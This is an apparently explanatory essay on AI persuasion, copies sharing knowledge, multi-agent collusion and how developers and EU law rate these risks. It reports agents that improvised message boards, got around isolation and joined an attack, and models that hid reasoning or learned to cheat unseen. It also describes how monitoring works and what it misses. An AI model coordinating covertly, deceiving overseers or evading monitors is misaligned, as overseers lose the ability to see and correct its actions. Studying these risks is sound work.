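The experiments with debaters measured single conversations, so they don't rule this out. Many people have since become attached to chatbots such as GPT-4o, much as Barnes expected. But the closest test of her assistant, the eight-week hidden campaign about basic income, hardly changed its users' opinions. Barnes estimated that persuasion was perhaps a tenth as dangerous as standard alignment failures.

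### Whether an AI can be dangerous only in conversation

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superhuman AI to kill everyone unless its development stops, argue that limiting a powerful AI to talking would not make it safe. They make this argument in *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Senior people in AI had suggested to them that a very persuasive AI could, without robots or laboratories, convince the world's politicians to ban dangerous AI development.

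Yudkowsky and Soares reply that politicians would be wary of a machine known for changing people's minds. If one leader's views changed completely after meeting it, few others would volunteer to meet it. To succeed anyway, the AI would have to predict many possible reactions and find the rare sequence of words that worked. It would need to be able to think at least the thoughts that humans can think, and it could apply the same abilities to other problems, including how to escape control. They compare expecting otherwise to training an AI to drive red cars and being surprised that it can drive blue ones. If ordinary good arguments would convince the politicians, people can present them now without the AI.

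This resembles the sceptic's idea that communication reveals an intelligence that would be dangerous even without it, although Yudkowsky and Soares also consider superhuman persuasion very dangerous in itself. Barnes thinks the abilities are less closely linked than they do, and that an AI could learn to persuade people in conversations lasting minutes or hours well before it could carry out a plan lasting years.

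The experiments so far support Barnes's view for moderate levels of persuasion. Part of the AI's advantage over the debaters came from throughput, and extra training made a small model about as persuasive as a much larger one. Neither result required the AI to be good at long-term strategy. But participants in those experiments had little reason to resist, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares write about persuading people who are on their guard and have much to lose. Persuasion that strong may well require general intelligence.

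### Reasons persuasion might not be enough

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* reports an argument between its author and a friend who thought that societies resist takeovers. The friend argued that a computer program with a security flaw stays vulnerable until someone fixes it, while people notice when something strange is happening and push back. The author replied that Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon all gained enormous power with human abilities alone, and that an AI could back several ambitious people at once, then concentrate on whichever made progress. The author added that it might also start with the head of an AI company, who already wants to believe that AI will turn out well.

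Famous dictators are a biased sample, because most people with similar ambitions failed and were forgotten. An AI could make up for a low success rate by backing many people only if the failures didn't expose it. Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of winning control of a country and a 1% chance of revealing what the AI is doing. Even with unlimited attempts, the AI would have only about a 9% chance of succeeding before it got caught.

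A commenter on the post suspected that superhuman persuasion would arrive later than superhuman mathematics, because evolution has shaped human minds much more for persuasion than for proofs. This can't be true of every kind of persuasion, since AI has already beaten elite debaters in text conversations. However, another commenter pointed out that cult leaders such as Charles Manson relied on drugs and power games as well as words. A third imagined a likeable but not especially intelligent AI that introduced talented people to one another and won their trust. Five such people working together might achieve a lot, with the AI contributing mainly by helping them coordinate.

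Persuasion may also get harder to improve. In the British experiments, each tenfold increase in computing power added about 1.8 points to a model's effect. At that rate, doubling an effect of 14 points would take about 60 million times as much computing power. This is a crude extrapolation, and better training after the main stage could increase the effect with much less computing power, as it did in the same experiments.

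An AI trying to persuade the public would probably also face rivals with AI of their own. One reader of the post thought this might spread power more evenly, because many more people could compete for influence. Kokotajlo expects the opposite, because large movements have more money and data to build persuasion tools, and the tools improve with use. The world could then end up with fewer and stronger ideologies. He also doubts that the truth would win a contest between equally good persuaders, because he thinks public reasoning has got worse during two decades of widespread internet use.

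AI persuasion could do damage even if no side gained the upper hand. Barnes worries that people would shut out any source that might manipulate them and raise their children on approved content. This would make them safer from persuasion but less able to cooperate with outsiders or learn that they were wrong.

AI agents may be easier to manipulate than people. Kokotajlo notes that an attacker who steals a copy of an AI can experiment on it until he finds the exact words that make it change sides. A swindler usually gets one chance with a bank clerk, who will remember a failed attempt. An attacker with a stolen copy could make a million attempts, erase the copy's memory after each, and use only the successful one on the real target.

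### How much identical copies could share

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton is more concerned about how AI systems could communicate with copies of themselves. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, Hinton (2023) contrasts these systems with computers that, like brains, rely on the quirks of one piece of hardware. When that hardware fails, its knowledge is lost unless another machine has already learned to imitate its outputs. He calls this way of passing on knowledge "a slow and painful process".

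Copies of a language model can share what they learn because they store knowledge in their parameters and all start with the same ones. Each copy can read different material and calculate how to change its parameters to absorb it. The copies then average these changes and all apply the result, so they stay identical and each learns something from what the others read. The University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page gives Hinton's estimate that this makes them millions of times more efficient than people at sharing information.

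A rough calculation shows where such large numbers come from. English text carries about one bit of information per letter, so a sentence of 100 letters carries about 100 bits. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, contains 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, the equivalent of 160 billion sentences. A person speaking 150 words a minute would need about 40,000 years to say that many sentences, while a data-centre link carrying 100 billion bits a second could transmit the model in less than three minutes. In CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton counts only about one bit per connection (parameter), which gives ten billion sentences for a model of this size.

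These figures exaggerate how much the copies learn from one another, because most of the bits repeat information every copy already has. *Just One Byte (per gradient)* (2023) describes a way to adjust a language model across several computers that exchange very little data. All the computers generate the same random direction in which to change the model, so each needs to send only one small number to specify how far to go. If a single byte can specify a change to every parameter, the number of parameters is a poor measure of how much new information passes between copies.

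Sharing weights (parameters) works only between copies of one model. Two models that learned separately may store the same knowledge in completely different places, in which case averaging their weights would not combine what they know. There may be partial exceptions. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) reports that inserting selected weights from one language model into another improved mathematical performance on average. Otherwise, one model has to learn by imitating the other's answers, a process called distillation. *Modern GLOM* (2026), citing Hinton, describes distillation as a much lower-bandwidth way to exchange information than sharing weights.

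Developers already pool learning across copies of a large model when they train it. After release, the model's parameters usually stay fixed, and its copies can share discoveries only as text or files. The agents behind the Hugging Face attack shared discoveries this way, even though most were copies of one model. To merge what they had learned, they would have needed access to their own parameters and to the infrastructure for training them.

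Merging would mainly help with pooling knowledge. It would help much less with coordination, which often needs only a short message. It wouldn't let an AI talk to people any faster, because people can still read only a few hundred words a minute. Averaging might also slow the spread of bad habits. If one copy in a thousand learned to cheat, the average would include only a thousandth of that copy's change, whereas a single cheat in a shared text record influenced nearly every agent that read it.

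### What human history implies for AI

Bostrom argues that humans dominate other animals because of a fairly small mental advantage, so an AI with a further advantage might dominate us. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whose review *Superintelligence 8* quotes, objected that brain size had increased much more before humans appeared, without a comparable gain in power. If human power came mainly from language and accumulated culture, as Henrich argues, then Bostrom's comparison leaves out the most important cause. People disagree about whether that makes AI less worrying.

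*How Smart Are Humans?*, a forum post, suggests that humans may be only about 1.5 times as intelligent as other primates and owe the rest of their power to complex language. On this view, acquiring language was a single step, so AI can't gain the same advantage over people who already have it. AI systems might then become geniuses without becoming incomprehensibly intelligent. The post cites children who grew up without human company as evidence that people achieve little without language, but it notes that neglect and abuse make such cases hard to interpret.

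A reader replied that language is a primitive way of passing on knowledge. A student can take years to learn part of what a great scientist knows, but copying a program loses nothing. The reader also expected humans to have a crude version of whatever made us dominant, because our ancestors would have started to take over as soon as their abilities were good enough. On this view, AI societies with better ways of communicating could gain as large an advantage over us as we gained over other apes.

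The post's author accepted that AI would have great advantages in copying and speed, but thought the source of its power mattered. If that power came from many copies working together, people could keep the copies apart and still get useful work from each one. The reader answered that a group of interacting copies would be as hard to control as one vastly intelligent machine. The message boards that OpenAI's agents improvised suggest that keeping agents apart is also difficult.

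Culture may also develop slowly for reasons that better communication can't remove. *Limits to Learning* argues that nearly everything clever that people do began as somebody else's trial and error. AlphaGo Zero mastered Go in days because it could play itself as many times as needed, but nobody can practise taking over the world inside a perfect simulation. An AI would have to try things in the real world, where people would notice its failures. This is a good reason to expect slower progress in politics or war than in mathematics, where computers can check the answers. The argument is less reassuring when many AI agents share their results, because every agent can learn from one agent's failure, as the agents on OpenAI's improvised board did.

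Both sides assume that we know what made humans powerful, but the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit doubts that we do. In 2023, Quintin Pope argued that humans advanced rapidly once they could pass on what they learned in their lifetimes, which other animals supposedly could not do. He concluded that the human case gives no reason to expect a similar jump in AI. Kulveit replied that many animals already pass information to their young, for instance through imitation. If so, the important change may have been something else, such as fire, easier coordination or symbols that people could copy accurately. Or it may have been the point when ideas began to spread to more than one new person on average, and so started to evolve by themselves.

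Kulveit imagines a world in which reciting one particular string of 128 bits gives people magical powers. People there could have had enough memory and speech to pass on the string long before anyone found it. Their sudden success would then come from finding the string, not from better communication. Since we can't rule out something like this in human history, he thinks we can't rule out sudden jumps in AI either. A critic responded that imitation conveys far less than speech, because it shows how to do something but not why it works. That is a fair point, but it doesn't settle whether language caused the human takeoff or merely had to be in place first.

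Today's language models learned from human culture, so they would have to use language better than people do to gain an advantage from it. Bostrom allows for this with what *Superintelligence 5* calls collective superintelligence, a group of lesser minds that improves with more members or better organisation. *Coordination explosion before intelligence explosion...?* suggests that rapid improvement in coordination could come before rapid improvement in intelligence. For example, a company's AI might notice how one programmer fixed a bug and tell the next programmer who ran into it. A reader doubted this because people have long tried very hard to solve coordination problems, and thought these might be the last problems that AI solves.

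Communication may also become more beneficial as agents become more intelligent, since Mythos 5, a more capable model, pooled knowledge much better than most models. But closer contact isn't always good for a group. Copies that repeatedly averaged their parameters would keep erasing their differences, which might leave them with fewer new ideas to choose from, as can happen when everyone in a group is connected to everyone else.

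### Harm without conversation

Some of the worst outcomes would require little or no persuasion. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes how a group could use AI to hack and seize control of military robots and other autonomous systems. Controlling a fraction of the armed forces might be enough, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army could not intervene. The leaders of those coups needed soldiers to follow them, and some soldiers would have refused. A hacker who controls military robots would not need to convince anyone that the cause is just.

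The reading group on Bostrom's book discussed an AI with even less ability to communicate, which can only buy and sell shares. If it traded well enough to acquire a large part of the world's wealth, it could disrupt the economy without writing a word. One participant objected that governments would close the stock markets first and make people trade in person. That seems likely if one trader were visibly winning everything, but less likely if the AI's gains came gradually through many accounts.

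*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that AI could cause a catastrophe without being hostile. If many essential institutions depend on the same AI model, its mistakes could affect all of them at once. Suppose 20 electricity companies each use an AI system that fails on 1% of days. If the systems fail independently, there is about an 18% chance that at least one fails on a given day, but the chance that all 20 fail is one in 10⁴⁰. If they all use the same model and it fails everywhere at once, the chance of any failure drops to 1%, but each failure affects all 20 companies. The average number of failures is the same in both cases.

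The systems in this example never exchange messages, so cutting the links between them would not help. It could make matters worse, because the first company to notice a fault might otherwise be able to warn the others. In theory, identical copies can also coordinate deliberately without messages, because they reason alike.

Sienicki and Sienicki warn against treating every disaster as a threat to humanity's survival. Because people live in many places and can adapt, anyone arguing that AI could cause extinction has to explain why intervention and recovery would both fail, whether the danger comes from persuasion or from silent failures. They also describe a slower danger that doesn't require lying, in which institutions hand more and more decisions to AI until people have no realistic way to take them back.

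How much an AI needs to communicate depends partly on what it still needs people to do. An AI that can't run power stations or build chips by itself would have to persuade, pay or threaten people to do it. When a reader of *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* asked what a superhuman persuader could do in that situation, someone replied that it could convince everybody that the alignment problem was solved, get people to build robots faster, and take over when it no longer needed anyone's help. If that is right, communicative capacity would add most to the danger while AI still depends on human labour.

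### Agents whose words people can read

Language can also make an agent easier to control. In a 2023 paper, the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argued that language agents reduce the risk of catastrophe. Language agents are programs that use a language model to record their goals, beliefs and plans in ordinary sentences, and reason from those sentences to decide what to do.

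Systems that learn their goals only from rewards can learn the wrong ones without anyone noticing. In one experiment, researchers trained a program on a video game where a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often ignored it and ran to the right. The user of a language agent can tell it in writing to get the coin, read the plan it produces, and correct the plan if it is to run right instead.

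An agent may have goals other than its written ones. Developers also train language models with rewards, and habits from that training can affect what an agent does regardless of its instructions. OpenAI's agents looked for one another on improvised boards because of such a habit, which nobody had written into their goals.

Even so, Wijk and colleagues were later able to use what those agents wrote to reconstruct who proposed an idea, who objected and who joined the attack. If the agents had coordinated by exchanging parameters or by thinking alike, investigators would have had to infer all this from the agents' actions.

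A model's written reasoning doesn't always disclose what influenced its answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints about the answers to test questions and checked whether models mentioned using them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints in 25% of the cases where it had used them, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 39%. OpenAI researchers reported in the same year that penalising a model for writing about its intention to cheat could teach it to keep cheating without mentioning it. These models are old now, but developers still face the temptation to penalise reasoning that looks bad, which is the easiest way to make it look better but may also make it less informative.

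Developers may also give up readable reasoning to gain speed. A model that chooses each word or word fragment from a list of 100,000 passes on at most 17 bits at a time. It could instead pass on 5,000 internal numbers of 16 bits each, or 80,000 bits. As with Hinton's copies, the raw count overstates the benefit, but researchers at Meta have already trained a small model to reason this way. People can follow what agents are thinking partly because agents still use a slow channel designed for humans. A faster channel could increase their communicative capacity and remove that safeguard.

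Agents that can communicate can also make deals. The legal scholar Peter Salib and Goldstein argued in 2024 that people and powerful AI systems might otherwise be in a prisoner's dilemma in which each side is tempted to attack first. They proposed letting AI systems own property and make contracts that courts would enforce. Both sides could then gain from many small trades, and an AI would have something to lose by attacking. Enforcement matters because a hostile AI would promise peace as readily as a friendly one. The proposal works only while people have something to offer or courts have some power over the AI. The agents that Anthropic set against one another reached truces by talking, but they were roughly equal in strength.

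The same ease of communication helps people who want to misuse AI. A criminal no longer needs to know how to program if he can describe what he wants in his own language, as the romance scammers in Cambodia did. He can also read the agent's plan, but he'll correct it only to make the fraud work better. Readable plans can protect his victims only if someone else reads them too, such as the company that runs the model. No one else can read them when he runs a freely available model on his own computer.

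## How developers, regulators and expert panels rate communicative ability

AI companies and governments must choose which abilities to guard against while arguments about future systems continue. Leading developers publish safety frameworks, which list the abilities they consider most dangerous and the precautions they will take once a model reaches a certain level. Laws and expert reports involve similar judgments. These documents add little new evidence about communication, but they show how people who build, regulate or study AI weigh the existing evidence.

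### One company in three has a threshold for manipulation

In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to the dangers it tracks, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own list. Under the April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and could reasonably be expected to cause severe, large-scale harm beyond what would happen without generative AI. Beating champion debaters on British policy would therefore not be enough alone to show that a chatbot meets the threshold.

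Google calls this threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially. It recommends protecting a manipulative model from theft about as well as one that could help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks. It decided against stricter protection, which would slow innovation, because manipulation does its harm more slowly and society can defend itself. The persuasion experiments partly support this, since most of the effects had faded within months, but fraud victims lose their money the same day.

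Google DeepMind (2026) tests for manipulation by recording participants' attitudes and then randomly assigning them to one of three conditions. One involves no AI. In the other two, a model tries to steer participants, with or without explicit instructions to manipulate. The researchers then measure participants' attitudes again, observe what they do, and debrief them. The tests cover both efficacy, or how well manipulation works, and propensity, or how readily the model resorts to it. A model that seldom manipulates people unprompted could still be very useful to someone who wants to defraud them.

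Such tests can't approach the threshold, because no ethical experiment can cause severe harm. Google has to infer from small changes in a study what a model could do to people who stand to lose much more than the participants.

OpenAI had tracked persuasion since 2023, and Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) notes that the company's recent models had already reached "medium" risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) limits tracking to risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A severe harm is one that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI says that persuasion does not meet these criteria, but does not specify which ones it fails. The company adds that many of the problems need society-wide solutions.

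Persuasion is clearly measurable, so it probably fails OpenAI's criteria on severity, novelty or speed. An AI-run fraud that took $10,000 from each victim would need 20 million victims to cause $200 billion in damage. Propaganda can contribute to thousands of deaths, as it probably did in Rwanda, but the organisers there needed only a radio station. OpenAI considers a harm new if AI makes it possible at a lower cost or for people who could not have done it before, so cheap, personalised propaganda arguably counts as new. The severity of a stolen election is harder to judge, because the damage may not include deaths or financial losses.

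According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company still deals with persuasion through its rules for how models behave, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. But OpenAI no longer sets a level of persuasive ability at which it promises to hold back a model until safeguards are ready. Fortune (2025) reports that some critics objected to removing persuasion from the framework, while others praised the new version's clearer categories.

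OpenAI's framework still includes communication as a part of other dangers. The company is studying whether models could carry out long cyberattacks without human direction, including by tricking people when necessary, and whether a model might collude with the AI systems that oversee it. One safeguard it suggests is denying a model the output channels it would need to do harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got around such isolation by turning a software service into a message board.

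A 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has four thresholds, which concern known chemical and biological weapons, new chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems in trusted positions, and the automation of research. None concerns persuasion. Anthropic leaves risks it considers less than catastrophic to its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society.

In its policy, Anthropic treats manipulation mainly as a sign that a model has the wrong goals. Before relying on AI in high-stakes work, a developer would probably need evidence that its models don't tend to deceive or manipulate users. Anthropic also expects AI to do much of the research behind future risk assessments, in which case a manipulative model might tamper with the evidence about its own safety. It would need to mislead only a few evaluators to do this, so an average shift in public opinion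 is a poor measure of this danger.

### What European law forbids

The European Union's AI Act has banned some kinds of manipulation since February 2025. Article 5 covers AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". To be banned, a system must also distort people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision", and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, stresses that a system is illegal only if it meets all the conditions. Its examples include chatbots that encourage self-harm.

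A chatbot that changes someone's mind with accurate facts is therefore legal, however persuasive it is. The most persuasive chatbots in the British experiments are harder to classify, since about 30% of their claims were inaccurate but nobody had told them to deceive. The characters on the Chinese studio's dating apps come much closer to what the ban covers, because they had instructions to hide that they were automated and users paid to keep talking to them.

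The ban applies if distorting behaviour is either the purpose of a system or its effect, so a company can break the law without intending to. The European Commission's *Recital 29*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives damage to physical health, psychological health or financial interests as examples of significant harm. A voter misled by a fake video may suffer none of these. The ban can still cover political manipulation, because these are only examples, but such a case is harder to prove than one about fraud.

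The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) reviews the regulation's list of banned AI practices. Just over 10% of the 547 people and organisations that responded to the Commission's consultation wanted further bans. One suggestion was to ban AI-generated personas in political messaging, but the Commission judged that this did not meet the standard for a ban. It thinks the most harmful companion and therapy chatbots may already be illegal, and plans to monitor the rest.

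The Commission had little experience to draw on, because authorities could not enforce the bans until 2 August 2026. In May, EU countries were still choosing those authorities. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission's guidelines on what the bans cover are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the wording means. An amendment adds two banned practices to the existing eight from December 2026, but both concern sexual images rather than persuasion.

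A separate part of the Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. The code lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks they must always consider, alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. It mentions in particular long conversations and cases where people can't tell that someone is influencing them.

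OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all signed the code, so OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to assess manipulation, a risk for which their own frameworks set no threshold. Anthropic's policy allows for this because the company uses separate documents to address legal requirements that go beyond the policy. The code leaves developers to propose the level at which manipulation becomes unacceptable, so signing it does not commit OpenAI or Anthropic to Google's threshold.

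### Risks that belong to a group

Under the code, developers should consider whether a model tends to collude or come into conflict with other AI systems, but these tendencies count as possible sources of the four main risks, not as a fifth risk. The fullest expert account of such problems is *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, which the Cooperative AI Foundation published in 2025. It describes three kinds of failure (miscoordination, conflict and collusion) and seven factors that make them more likely. Communication affects most of these factors and can often either raise or lower the risk.

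| Risk factor | What can go wrong | How communication matters |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Agents know different things and may hide them | Messages can share the facts or misrepresent them |
| Network effects | A small change in who is linked to whom alters the whole system | Links carry cheats and errors, but also corrections |
| Selection pressures | Training or competition favours bad behaviour | Training can reward agents for finding a forbidden channel |
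| Destabilising dynamics | Agents keep reacting to one another until events get out of hand | Reacting to prices or moves may be enough, without any messages |
| Commitment and trust | Agents can't rely on each other's promises and miss chances to cooperate | Talk helps only if promises are believable |
| Emergent agency | A group gains goals or abilities that no member has | Members can divide up work and build on each other's results |
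| Multi-agent security | Attackers exploit the connections between agents | One harmful instruction can pass from agent to agent |

A better communication channel can reduce miscoordination between agents but make collusion easier, so a company that measured only how well its agents communicate could not tell which failures to expect. It would also need to know the agents' goals and who would be harmed if they achieved them.

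This report describes how things could go wrong, not how likely each failure is, and it sets no threshold for action. Many of its examples came from simulations, games and older software, because few AI agents were working together in public when it appeared. Since then, the agents behind the Hugging Face attack have shown several factors occurring together in a real case. Training had rewarded some of them for improvising communication channels, and together they completed experiments that no single agent could have.

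The second International AI Safety Report, written by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, appeared in February 2026. It concluded that AI-written content can change beliefs as effectively as human writing in experiments, and that people had used AI for manipulation in the real world but not yet widely. It treated interacting agents mainly as a reliability problem, in which one agent's mistake can spread to others before a person can step in. The report predates both AI's full defeat of the debaters and the July attack, so an updated version might express more concern about persuasion in conversation and about agents that cooperate deliberately.

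### Changes since the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI announced the largest known changes on 18 August 2026. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for models the company planned to release. Its largest planned training run of that kind remained on hold. The company also isolated risky work more strictly from the internet and its other networks, and removed shared services that might be vulnerable. These steps should make it harder for the agents to find one another, since they had met through such a service.

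OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which it estimates uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being checked. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. Detectors check a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. Unauthorised messages between agents are not on that list, though the detectors might catch them if the agents were discussing how to get past a safeguard. On the improvised message board at OpenAI, agents exchanged requests and findings for more than a day before the attack began.

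Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is rewriting its safety framework. The announcement mentions neither persuasion nor a threshold for what groups of agents can do. OpenAI was still applying the existing framework two weeks later, when it declared in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model with a critical level of cybersecurity ability.

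All three companies' thresholds mainly concern what a single model can do, sometimes with tools, partly because a company can give one model the same test before each release. A group's abilities also depend on the number of agents, how long they run, their goals and the channels they find. A test of one agent can therefore miss what a group will do, as when agents that rarely cheated alone nearly always did so after seeing a teammate succeed. Google acknowledges part of this problem when it predicts that faster AI research will come from models working within larger systems, not from a model alone.

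The law has a similar gap, because the EU's ban on manipulation protects "a person or a group of persons". It doesn't cover an agent that deceives another company's agent unless the deception also distorts what people do. OpenAI can isolate its own agents and monitor what they write, but it can't control other developers' agents that they meet on a public website.
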